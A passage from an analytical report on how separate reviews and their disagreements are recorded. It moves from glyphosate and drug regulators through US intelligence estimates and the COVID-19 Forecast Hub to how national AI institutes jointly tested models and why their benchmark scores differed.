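In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classified glyphosate as a possible human carcinogen in 1985, but reversed that classification in 1991 and has rejected a link with cancer since. In 2016 it asked an outside panel for advice. Some members accepted the agency's description of glyphosate as "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans", while others thought the evidence suggested a cancer risk. The EPA kept its description, but in 2022 a federal court found the agency's reasoning on cancer inadequate and sent the question back to it.

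In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled 7–2 in *Monsanto v. Durnell* that nobody can sue a manufacturer under state law for leaving a cancer warning off a label if the EPA approved the label without one (Hjelmaas, 2026, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). The ruling makes the EPA's judgement decisive for labels, so any mistake the agency makes will now affect every state. The Court did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer.

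Juries are poorly equipped to settle toxicological questions, but the lawsuits had produced evidence that no regulator had found. Internal documents showed that Monsanto employees had helped write a 2000 review of glyphosate's safety without being named as authors. Other scientists and officials cited the review for years, and the journal retracted it in 2025.

The EPA plans to publish a new assessment of glyphosate by the end of 2026. In September it agreed to share research with the US health department, according to National Law Review's *EPA and HHS Announce New Scientific Partnership to Strengthen Glyphosate Review* (2026). Experts from the National Cancer Institute and other health agencies will help identify gaps in the evidence, but the EPA alone will decide what to conclude. In November, researchers at the National Institutes of Health, part of the health department, released three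 analyses that link glyphosate to cancer. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026) contrasts them sharply with the EPA's position. The group campaigns against pesticides, and the analyses had not yet been peer reviewed.

### What the dispute cost in public trust

The petition and the lawsuits show that many people did not accept the regulators' assurances. Inside Retail's *How has the US changed course on pesticides?* reports that Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, had faced tens of thousands of claims from Roundup users. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court split over Roundup cancer warning lawsuit* (2026) mentions an April 2026 poll in which nearly 7 in 10 people supported greater restrictions on pesticides. But people can want stricter rules for many reasons, so the poll does not measure trust in regulators or how much the disagreement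 reduced it.

Some of the distrust probably came from the secrecy and from Monsanto's conduct, and would have existed without IARC. A single reassuring verdict might also have damaged trust more later, once the company's documents became public. In 2015 the public had no agreed account of why the two bodies differed. When EFSA and another EU agency reach substantially different scientific opinions, EU law requires them to resolve the difference or publish a joint document explaining it. The rule does not bind IARC, so readers had to piece the explanation together from hostile articles.

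### One test for many countries

Most of the animal studies in this dispute came from a system designed to avoid repeated testing. In 1981 the OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries that now has 38 members, adopted a decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data. If a laboratory in one member country follows the OECD's test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice when it tests a chemical, every other member must accept the data for its own assessment. Several non-member countries, including India and Brazil, have since joined the system.

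The guidelines specify how to run each kind of test. The laboratory principles cover planning, record-keeping and archiving, and national inspectors check that laboratories follow them. Governments accept the data but remain free to draw their own conclusions, so they judge shared data separately instead of each relying on its own.

This system saves animals and money. A standard cancer study uses 400 animals, with 50 males and 50 females in each of three dose groups and a control group. If all 38 OECD members required their own study, they would use about 15,000. The OECD estimated in 2019 that its chemicals programme, in which this system plays the largest part, saves governments and companies more than €300 million a year.

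The drawback is that every country depends on the same few studies. In the 1970s, American inspectors discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which tested drugs and pesticides for many companies, had falsified results. Regulators later judged most of the studies they checked to be invalid. The scandal was one reason for the laboratory principles, which make fraud harder. But Portier and colleagues note that following the principles does not guarantee that a study is well designed.

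A single study can also miss a real effect by chance. In the earlier example, a pairwise comparison detected a rise in tumours from 1% to 6% only about 12% of the time. Combining the results of four such studies would raise the detection rate to more than 80%. One study with four times as many animals would be equally likely to detect the rise, but it could not reveal a fault specific to its laboratory.

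Glyphosate had several studies in each species because several manufacturers had tested it, but a chemical with a single maker may have only one per species. Requiring a second laboratory to repeat the most important study would use 400 more animals, rather than 15,000, and would give every country most of the benefit of separate data.

Repeating a test does not help if its guideline has a gap. The standard cancer test starts dosing after the animals are weaned, so no number of repeats would detect a cancer that only exposure before birth can cause. The Ramazzini researchers could look for one because they did not follow that design. However, the German institute found that this also made their results hard to compare with the regulatory studies.

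### Thalidomide and the American review

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. Doctors in dozens of countries prescribed it, often for nausea in pregnancy. In September 1960 the American company Merrell applied to sell it in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency a month before.

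By law, Merrell could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey and her colleagues found the safety evidence too weak and asked for more. Each time Merrell sent an inadequate answer, the 60 days began again. In February 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a Scottish doctor, Leslie Florence, whose patients had suffered nerve damage after taking the drug for months. She reasoned that a drug that damaged adults' nerves might harm a fetus, and asked Merrell for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy.

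Merrell had none. In November 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe limb defects in newborns, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug. Merrell gave up its application in March 1962. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. About 17 of them were American, because Merrell had given tablets to over 1,000 doctors to try on patients while the FDA considered the application.

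If the FDA had relied on the drug's acceptance in Europe, Americans could have bought it by the end of 1960. West Germany, where the drug was first sold, did not require a regulator to judge a drug's safety before sale, so no regulator there had reviewed it before Kelsey did. Kelsey also had separate data, because Florence had observed patients in a country that already used the drug. The case therefore does not show one regulator catching another's misreading of the same evidence.

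Part of the protection came from the delay itself, which gave the German and Australian doctors time to discover the harm. When a drug is good, the same delay deprives patients of a treatment, and by the 1970s critics were complaining of an American "drug lag". Regulators therefore cannot treat every slow second review as a success.

### How often American and European regulators agree

The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) now review most important new drugs separately. In *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications* (Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues, 2019), officials from the two agencies compared the decisions both had made on 107 applications between 2014 and 2016. The agencies initially agreed in 91% of cases. Agreement rose to 98% after companies resubmitted applications or asked for re-examination.

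In most of the early disagreements, the EMA approved a drug that the FDA had first turned down. Brennan (2019), in *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval*, reports that the FDA usually changed its mind after receiving data that the EMA had already seen in its first review. The FDA approved Ninlaro, a multiple myeloma drug, early, while the EMA refused it and later reversed that decision. Two drugs remained approved only in Europe: corifollitropin alfa for fertility treatment and ataluren for a muscle-wasting disease.

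Kashoki and colleagues also compared the type of approval and the patients it covered. The agencies diverged most often because they drew different conclusions about how well a drug worked, and next most often because they had received different clinical data. Companies often applied to the FDA first, so the EMA had additional trials or longer follow-up, particularly for cancer drugs. The EMA was then more likely to grant a standard approval where the FDA had granted an accelerated one, which rests on preliminary evidence. Some of the divergence therefore came from different, or at least later, data rather than from different judgement.

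The 91% agreement is weak evidence that a second review adds little, because both agencies approve most applications and would often agree by chance. The National Academies' *FDA and EMA Collaboration* (2024) gives approval rates of 82% at the FDA and 89% at the EMA for drugs for common conditions between 2015 and 2020. Two agencies with these rates would agree on 75% of applications even if they decided independently. This is only a rough benchmark, because the period and the drugs differ from those in the comparison.

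The study also cannot show how often both agencies were wrong, because it did not follow the drugs after approval. Their agreement is not fully independent confirmation, because they exchange information in expert groups and follow common international guidelines. The EMA credits this cooperation for some of the alignment. If cooperation has led the agencies to share a mistaken assumption, they will agree more often because they make the same errors. The sample also covered a short period and included many cancer drugs.

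A few later cases show what a separate review can add. The FDA approved glutamine for sickle cell disease after a trial in which patients taking it had, on average, fewer hospital visits for painful crises. In 2019 the EMA's committee concluded that the main study did not show that the drug worked. Doctors who knew both judgements had reason to be less confident in either than doctors who knew only one.

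For rare diseases, the FDA's and EMA's lists of approved drugs differ more than the agencies' judgements do. The National Academies counted 33 rare-disease drugs that only the FDA had approved between 2018 and 2022. Only seven of these had been refused by the EMA or withdrawn by the company. In most of the other cases, the company had not applied in Europe or the EMA had not finished its review. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* (Ding, Hopkins and Martin, 2026) finds that the gap is growing, but its count includes drugs that the EMA authorised without the special status for rare diseases. In those cases the agencies did not disagree about whether the drug works.

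### Two national teams within one European review

The EMA builds a second opinion into its own process. Its committee on human medicines appoints two members from different countries, a rapporteur and a co-rapporteur, to lead each assessment. Each works with a team of assessors, mainly from their own national agency. According to EUPATI's *Assessment, opinion and EC decision*, the two teams evaluate the medicine independently. Each reports on the medicine's effects, the weaknesses of the data and the questions the company should answer. Other committee members then peer-review both reports.

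In the traditional version, each team completed its own report by day 80 of the procedure, before the committee compared them. By day 120 the committee agreed on one list of questions for the company. After the company replied, the rapporteurs wrote a joint report, and the committee gave its opinion by day 210. The teams therefore fully duplicated each other's work only in the first reading of the evidence. Duplication is most useful at this stage because an objection that neither team raises by day 120 may never reach the company.

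During the COVID-19 pandemic, the EMA cut this duplication to free staff for urgent work. According to the agency, only the rapporteur still wrote a full report by day 80. The co-rapporteur critiqued it and added further questions by day 95. The later stages did not change. For extensions of existing approvals unrelated to COVID-19, the co-rapporteur was mostly no longer involved. The EMA's template from August 2025 is headed "Rapporteurs' Day 82 assessment report" and names both rapporteurs, which suggests that the agency has not returned to two full reports as standard.

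A critic who starts from another team's report can concentrate on its weak points, but may also accept that team's view of what matters. Suppose each team would miss a serious flaw 20% of the time. Two independent teams would both miss it 4% of the time. If reading a report that does not mention the flaw doubles the critic's chance of missing it, to 40%, both would miss it 8% of the time, which is twice as often as with separate reports but less than half as often as with one team alone. A critique might therefore suit a routine medicine better than one with unusual risks. It also leaves no record of what the co-rapporteur would have concluded without reading the first report, which matters to anyone considering copying the system for another field, such as AI.

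Both versions rely on the same data from the company. Two teams can catch each other's misreadings, but neither will notice a fabricated patient record unless the fabrication leaves traces in the file. To detect fabrication that leaves none, regulators depend on inspections of the trial sites.

The EMA and the FDA use a fuller form of parallel work when they advise companies on planned trials. *Considering Global Development?* explains that a company in their joint programme sends both agencies the same questions. Each agency prepares its own assessment before discussing it with the other and meeting the company. Each sends its own letter, so they can disagree in writing. The meeting happens before the trial, when the company can still change the design. If the agencies disagree only after the trial is finished, it may be too late to collect the evidence that would settle the question.

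### Relying on somebody else's review

Small agencies cannot examine every new drug in full, so many rely on a larger agency's review. Australia's regulator, for example, can do a targeted assessment that builds on the FDA's review, according to RAPS, an association for people who work in regulation. This gives a country access to expertise it could not afford and lets its staff spend their time on local questions, such as whether the drug suits its patients and hospitals.

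Relying on another regulator's review does not necessarily save time. *FDA first to global follow-on*, a 2026 study of fast-tracked cancer drugs, found that 5 of 18 Australian approvals matched the FDA's in every respect it examined. Australia took a median of 394 days to review those five and 382 days for the others. The sample is small, and Australia may not have relied on the FDA's review even where the approvals matched.

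The same study found that in 19 of 28 European approvals, the EMA used the same main trials as the FDA but differed on at least one point of analysis. American and European approvals therefore give a hospital evidence from two separate assessments of the trials. An Australian approval adds much less if Australia relied on the American review.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a regulator did a full review of a drug or relied on another regulator's. In answers published by the drug industry body EFPIA, the EMA said that it knew of no authoritative public list of the regulators that rely on others, and that each authority decides for itself how to use the EMA's reports. A drug approved in thirty countries may have had thirty full reviews or only two, and if the first review contained a mistake, the other approvals could make that mistake look like settled fact.

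## Intelligence estimates and epidemic forecasts: recording and combining separate judgements

Readers can tell how many separate opinions support a conclusion only if someone has recorded them. American intelligence agencies print dissents inside their joint estimates, and in 1976 they let outsiders write a competing estimate. During the COVID-19 pandemic, forecasters stored every team's predictions in one format and scored them against the deaths that followed.

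### A rival team on Soviet forces

A National Intelligence Estimate is a joint judgement by the US intelligence agencies, written for the president and senior officials. In the 1970s, one of the most important covered the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, believed that the estimates on this subject had for years understated the growth of Soviet forces. In 1975 its chairman proposed that a second group analyse the same secret data. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, put the idea off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it.

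*The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*, a 1978 report by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, describes an exercise in which two teams judged the same data in parallel. Team A was the agency analysts already working on the 1976 estimate. Team B consisted of three outside groups. Two examined technical questions, and the third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet objectives. The teams drafted separately, with only occasional contact, and then met three times to argue over the results.

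Pipes's group concluded that the Soviet Union was building forces to fight and win a nuclear war. It accused the agencies of mirror-imaging, or assuming that an adversary thinks as you do. American doctrine held that neither side could win a nuclear war because each could destroy the other. According to Senator Malcolm Wallop, who defended Team B, the official 1976 estimate mentioned that Soviet planners thought in terms of winning, but still measured both sides' forces by the American doctrine.

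The committee found the technical groups the most useful, because both sides learned from the discussion. It concluded that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome on Soviet objectives. Senator Gary Hart called the whole exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. Senator Daniel Moynihan thought it reasonable to pick people who disagreed with the official view, since their job was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading.

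### How later evidence judged Team B

The committee declined to say which team was right. Wallop objected that the quality of an estimate depends above all on its accuracy, and some of Team B's estimates can be checked against later evidence. According to *It's Time to Bench Team B*, an opinion piece from the Center for American Progress, Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers able to strike the United States by 1984, but the Soviets had deployed only 235. Team B also suspected them of developing a submarine that sonar could not detect. It found no evidence of one, and suggested that the submarine might already be in service because it seemed to have evaded detection.

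In 1989 the CIA reviewed its threat assessments from 1974 to 1986 and found that it had "substantially overestimated" the Soviet threat every year. The estimates of the 1960s had been too low. Wallop recalled that they first predicted that the Soviet Union would not try to match the number of American missiles, and then that it would not greatly exceed that number. So when the board chose a team to correct this underestimation, the agencies were probably no longer making that mistake.

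A rival who thinks official figures are too low will always add disagreement, but will improve the average only if the figures really are too low. If the agencies had forecast 300 bombers, averaging that with Team B's 500 would have given 400, much further from the true 235 than the agencies' own figure.

Team B still has defenders. One, quoted in the Wikipedia article *Team B*, claims that Russian sources show it was "fundamentally correct on all the key issues". The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with exposing mirror-imaging and other habits that still distort American assessments. Counts of bombers cannot show what Soviet leaders intended, so the case against Team B is much stronger on its weapons estimates than on its reading of Soviet doctrine. Moynihan noted in 1978 that Team B's view had gone from heresy to respectability in Washington,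 but this influence does not show that the view was accurate.

The exercise was also hard to learn from because the two reports did not answer the same questions. The board and Bush had agreed that Team B would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate, but Pipes's group spent much of its effort criticising far older estimates. The agencies sent fairly junior analysts to debate prestigious opponents. Somebody then leaked a one-sided account to the press. The committee recommended that future outside panels represent a broad range of views, and that estimates openly state differences of judgement, with the evidence and reasoning behind them.

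### Who dissented on Iraq in 2002

Printed dissents were a normal part of estimates by 2002. That October, as President George W. Bush considered invading Iraq, most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding the nuclear weapons programme it had run before the 1991 Gulf War. Their main evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. They believed the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed.

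The Department of Energy, whose laboratories had expertise in centrifuges, thought the tubes were probably for ordinary artillery rockets. It nevertheless accepted, on other evidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted both claims. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and interviewed Iraqi scientists. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), by a panel that Bush had appointed, compares its findings with the agencies' views:

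| Body | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | Yes | Yes |
| National Security Agency and National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Yes | Yes |
| Department of Energy | Probably not | Yes |
| State Department's intelligence bureau | Probably not | Evidence inadequate |
| Iraq Survey Group, after the invasion | No, for rockets | No, it had ended in 1991 |

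On the tubes, four agencies outvoted two, but the six votes rested on fewer than six technical assessments. The CIA relied on the army's National Ground Intelligence Center to rule out rockets. The center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of a rocket Iraq already made, which used tubes of the same alloy and exactly the same size. Of the two dissenting agencies, the State Department's bureau accepted the Energy Department's technical judgement, though it also had its own reasons, such as how little Iraq had done to conceal the purchases.

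The agencies that agreed Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme did so for different reasons. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but gave weight to reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, which no other agency thought significant. The commission considered the department's position flawed because the evidence apart from the tubes was thin. A commentary by the Carnegie Endowment (2005) quotes an analyst who said that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. Its vote left the State Department's bureau alone in dissenting on this, the most important question.

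### Why the printed dissents had little effect

*Key Judgments* (2002), the summary of the secret estimate, opens with the warning that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked. A note there directs readers to the State Department bureau's two-paragraph view at the end of the summary. The Energy Department's dissent is a single sentence in brackets, which begins by agreeing that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. The claim about African uranium is on page 24 of the full estimate, while the bureau's description of it as "highly dubious" is in an annex on page 84. The agencies later withdrew the main report behind the claim because it was based on forged documents.

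Only officials with access to the whole estimate could read these dissents. The CIA's public version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), began "Iraq has continued" where the secret text had "We judge that Iraq has continued". It left out the State Department bureau's statement and said that all intelligence experts agreed Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons. It mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that these specialists included the government's centrifuge experts.

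The president's daily briefings had a similar fault. The WMD Commission found that their headlines and repetition of doubtful reports overstated the case. The CIA told senior officials that the agencies disagreed about the tubes, but added that the rocket explanation was probably an Iraqi cover story. It thus treated evidence for rockets as evidence of deception, much as Team B had explained away the missing submarine.

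A simple comparison between the tubes and the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied might have settled the argument. A CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications, but in early September 2002 the agency refused, saying it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. The estimate recorded the disagreement, but nobody was responsible for resolving it. The Arms Control Association criticised the agencies for appearing to treat some dissents as trivial and for failing to examine technical disputes thoroughly.

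More prominent dissents might not have changed the decision to go to war, which also depended on the president's aims and on how much risk he would accept after the attacks of September 2001.

### The case for and against a central director

The WMD Commission said the agencies were "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraqi weapons. It blamed poor information, serious errors of analysis and a failure to explain how much the judgements rested on assumptions. It found no sign that the agencies had distorted evidence. The Carnegie Endowment doubted that bad analysis fully explained the errors, since the same managers and methods had produced more cautious estimates from 1998 to 2001.

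In December 2004 Congress created a Director of National Intelligence to integrate fifteen agencies. The commission urged the president to back the director strongly, because the CIA and the Pentagon's agencies would try to evade central control. The handling of information about Iraq's rocket tubes is an argument for such a post. The Energy Department had circulated the tubes' dimensions in August 2001, but the rocket analysts at the National Ground Intelligence Center said they had never received this information. A director who could see both agencies' work might have noticed that the analysts lacked it.

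To keep the agencies from thinking alike, the commission recommended at least one outside research institute to challenge accepted views. The agencies would pay for it, but it would be largely independent of their managers. The commission suggested founding more than one so that they would compete.

Moynihan had made the opposing case in 1978. He accepted that central management might reduce rivalry between agencies, but feared that analysts would find it harder to reach conclusions unwelcome to senior officials. Wallop wanted competing teams and no new mechanisms for reaching consensus. The Iraq estimate gives them some support, because the agencies that were right about the tubes belonged to neither the CIA nor the Pentagon. The estimate might have contained no dissent if one agency had written it alone.

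In May 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, dismissed the two most senior officials of the National Intelligence Council, which writes the joint estimates. Weeks earlier, the council had contradicted the president's claims about the Venezuelan government's control of a criminal gang. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. Whatever the reason, one person could remove the people in charge of every joint estimate. These cases suggest that a director should be able to make agencies share evidence but have no power over what they conclude from it.

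### How the COVID-19 Forecast Hub worked

Intelligence agencies mostly write their judgements in prose, which makes them hard to combine or score. In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub to collect numerical forecasts. Universities, companies, government laboratories and individuals submitted forecasts, including forecasts of how many deaths each state would report in each of the next four weeks. Forecasters could use any method, but all had to express their uncertainty as a central estimate and a set of ranges with stated probabilities.

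The hub published a combined forecast every week, and the CDC used it in its public statements. For most of the period, the organisers took the median of the teams' forecasts at each probability level, so a single extreme forecast had little influence.

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored the forecasts of deaths over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. They included 28 models that had produced forecasts regularly enough, among them the combined forecast and a baseline that projected the latest week's deaths forward. These models made 556,050 predictions for 55 places (the states, several territories and the whole country).

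The scoring rule rewards forecasters for narrow ranges but penalises them when the outcome falls outside. For a range meant to contain the outcome 80% of the time, the score is:

score = width of the range + 10 × distance by which the outcome missed it

Lower scores are better. If a state reports 220 deaths, a team that gave a range of 100 to 200 scores 300, which is the width of its range (100) plus 10 times the 20 deaths by which it missed. A more cautious team with a range of 50 to 250 scores 200, and a bold one with 140 to 160 scores 620. If the state had reported 150 deaths, the bold team would have had the best score, 20. The penalty for a miss is larger for ranges with a higher stated probability. Cramer and colleagues combined such scores with the error of the central estimate and compared each model with the baseline.

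| Forecast | Error relative to baseline | How often the 95% range contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Combined forecast | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 86% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 31% |

The combined forecast had 39% less error than the baseline, the best result, but two individual models came close. Its main advantage was that a health official did not need to know in advance which team would do well. Nine models did no better than the baseline, and the ranking changed from week to week and state to state. The combined forecast ranked first less often than any other model. But it was the only one to finish in the top half more than 75% of the time, and the only one to beat the baseline in every location.

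Combined forecasts do not always perform better than individual ones. *Computational models predicting the early development of the COVID-19 pandemic in Sweden*, a systematic review, notes that various individual models did better than the combined one in a similar project in Germany and Poland.

### Failures when the trend changed

Models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, and so did the combined forecast. During some waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, its 95% ranges contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. Its worst four-week forecasts came in early December 2020, during the winter surge, when 15 of 26 other models did better.

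Hospitals most needed a warning in those weeks. The models had different designs, but nearly all used reported case counts, and only 7 of the 28 explicitly assumed that people's behaviour would change during the forecast period. When most teams extend the current trend, the median forecast does too, even if a few teams expect the trend to turn.

The hub kept those few forecasts, so anyone could check whether a team that predicted a turn was skilled or always predicted one. Cramer and colleagues warn that scoring forecasters only on weeks when the trend changed would reward those who always expect drastic change, so a fair score must also count false alarms.

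The CDC now runs similar hubs for hospital admissions with COVID-19 and influenza. In September 2025 Google researchers reported that an AI system had written 14 models that beat the COVID-19 hub's combined forecast. They tested the models on a season that was already over, which is easier than forecasting live. They could make the comparison because the hub's forecasts were public and in one format.

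### What makes a dissent usable

The Iraq estimate named the agencies that disagreed, whereas the UN's AI panel does not name members who disagree. It also gave the agencies' reasons, so an expert could see that the argument depended on whether the tubes suited rockets. But the dissents included no numbers. Nobody could tell whether the State Department's bureau put the chance of a revived programme at 10% or 40%, and the only way to combine its view with the others was to count votes. The shorter public version omitted even the names and reasons.

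The hub had the opposite weakness, because its format showed exactly how far apart the teams' forecasts were but not why a team expected deaths to fall. Scores also made it possible to weight teams by their record instead of counting them equally. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach on 22 models. An assessment that asked for a probability and a short explanation would show readers both how far apart the judgements were and the reasoning behind them.

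A common format works only for questions that everyone understands in the same way and whose answers will become known. The warning that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon "if left unchecked" could not be scored after the United States invaded. The hub had a milder version of this problem, because it asked for forecasts that allowed for every possible change in policy and behaviour, but most teams assumed a particular course of events.

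Catastrophic risks are harder still because they offer few outcomes to score. Cramer and colleagues could check up to 17,006 predictions from each model in the hub, though many of these were closely related. Suppose one adviser puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. Twenty years without a catastrophe would be 82% likely if the first is right and 98% likely if the second is. A government that initially gave each adviser a 50% chance of being right would still give the first 45% after those 20 years. It could score both advisers on related questions that can be answered sooner, but skill at those may not carry over to forecasting rare disasters.

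When the final outcome cannot be scored in time, a dissent is most useful if it identifies a smaller question that somebody can check immediately, as they could check the dimensions of an Italian rocket in 2002.

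## How independent current evaluations of AI systems are from one another

AI evaluators work for different organisations, but they often test the same few companies' models with the same benchmarks and software. A fault in any of these could mislead several evaluators at once. The clearest evidence comes from national institutes that tested models together and published where their results differed.

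### Who tests AI systems and who controls access

Developers test their own models before release. National institutes, private evaluators such as METR and university researchers test them from outside, usually with the developer's permission. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has no legal power to demand access to a model, whereas the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission do so to evaluate general-purpose models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation belongs to NIST, the national standards agency. In 2025 the commerce secretary told the center to help industry develop voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

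Some arrangements would have many governments rely on one test. Scale AI, a private company, announced a partnership with the US institute to develop tests. Developers could have a model tested once and share the results with institutes around the world. As with shared chemical studies, this would avoid a lot of repeated work, but any mistake in the test would affect every institute that used the results.

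Developers also decide how closely outsiders can examine their models. Some testers can only send prompts and read the replies, while others can inspect a model's internal workings. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that prompt-only access is too limited for many rigorous audits. It adds that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

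Adan and colleagues examined twelve projects that evaluated AI for African languages, users or institutions. One was Uhura, a benchmark designed by the African research community Masakhane. Its creators, several of whom were affiliated with a model provider, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic with the help of free credits from OpenAI. None of the twelve projects documented access to unreleased models or to the internals of proprietary ones, so they produced their evidence after the companies had decided to release the models.

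Adan and colleagues rated African teams' independence as partial at best where the teams designed a test but outsiders controlled the computers, funding or model access. They acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes being able to run and repeat tests.

Developers' control of access can also lead outside testers to make the same mistake. If a company gives three testers only a few days each with a model, all three may miss hazards that take weeks to find, even if they use entirely different methods.

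### The international network of institutes

In November 2024 the US institute founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which held its first meeting in San Francisco. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and the UK's new role as coordinator.

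The members have different political aims. NIST says that the American center takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, and that it will advocate for US interests. Members with different aims are unlikely to all face the same political pressure, but they can still choose the same methods.

The network has published three joint testing exercises, and Adan and colleagues found no later one:

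| Exercise | Models | Who ran them | What the testers shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | US, UK and Singapore | Three public benchmarks |
| Languages and cyber, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Singapore for all ten languages, Japan and Australia for one each, UK for cyber | Translated prompts and one automated grader |
| AI agents, July 2025 | Four main models, unnamed | Singapore for fraud and data leaks; UK, EU and Australia for cyber; France and Korea for variations | Tasks, two automated graders and code for a cyber benchmark |

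Most of these models have open weights, so the institutes could download and test them without asking the developer. But governments can learn little from the exercises about how well the institutes would agree on an unreleased model that they could only access through its developer.

### Three institutes test one model

The best example of several bodies separately testing the same model is the pilot described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. American, British and Singaporean teams ran Meta's Llama-3.1 405B on two public benchmarks. They used benchmarks on which most leading models already scored well because they wanted to learn about the testing process rather than the model.

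On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore initially scored 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to how the software extracted the final answer from each reply and to the limit on reply length. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

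A government with only Singapore's first result would have underestimated the model's score by about six points and had no sign of the error. Repeating the benchmark exposed the error because one team's set-up, rather than the questions, had caused it.

The gap on SQuAD2.0 had a different cause. This benchmark asks questions about short texts, some of which do not contain the answer, to see whether a model will invent one. The score, called F1, combines how much of an answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes:

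| Institute | Instructions to the model | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Basic, no examples | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | Basic, four examples | 77.5 |
| US | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The UK and US scores are 9.4 points apart, although neither team's stated margin of error was more than half a point. Nobody had made a mistake. The three teams had agreed to try different instructions, and the American team had spent more time finding ones that helped the model. The stated margins leave out the effect of choosing different instructions, so a reader with only one of the scores would have thought it far more certain than it was.

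If the question is whether a model can do something dangerous, the highest of the three scores would be more informative than their average, because an attacker would look for the instructions that work best. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes found it useful to report the whole range of scores across different instructions.

### Fewer repeated tests after the pilot

The institutes concluded from the pilot that they should agree on their methods earlier. For the cyber tests of February 2025, they settled on the same instructions before starting. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this saved time they would otherwise have spent reconciling results. The UK then ran both cyber benchmarks itself, including one that France had developed.

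Singapore ran the language tests in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin. No second institute tested the other eight languages, so there was no independent run that might have exposed a mistake like the one in Singapore's first GSM8K score. Singapore repeated the English test three times, but repeating a test with the same software will not reveal a fault in that software.

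In the exercise on agents, more institutes ran models, but they mostly divided the work instead of duplicating it. Singapore ran the main tests of fraud and data leaks once for each model and language. Korea tried one of the two models at different settings, and France ran a model of its own choice. For the cyber tests, the UK, the EU and Australia started from a common baseline, and then each changed different settings.

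Dividing the work let the institutes cover more languages and settings than any of them could have alone. But Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. A result published in the names of ten members can therefore have been produced by only one or two of them. There is no record of Canada or Kenya running models in any of the three exercises. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring tools. The published records do not show whether Canada and Kenya chose these roles.

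### Faults in shared software and tasks

The pilot used two software platforms for running evaluations, Singapore's Moonshot and the UK's Inspect. Later, Singapore ran the language and fraud tests on Moonshot, and the UK ran the cyber tests on Inspect. Both platforms are open source. If many evaluators use the same platform, more people will look for its bugs, but any bug they miss will affect everyone using the platform.

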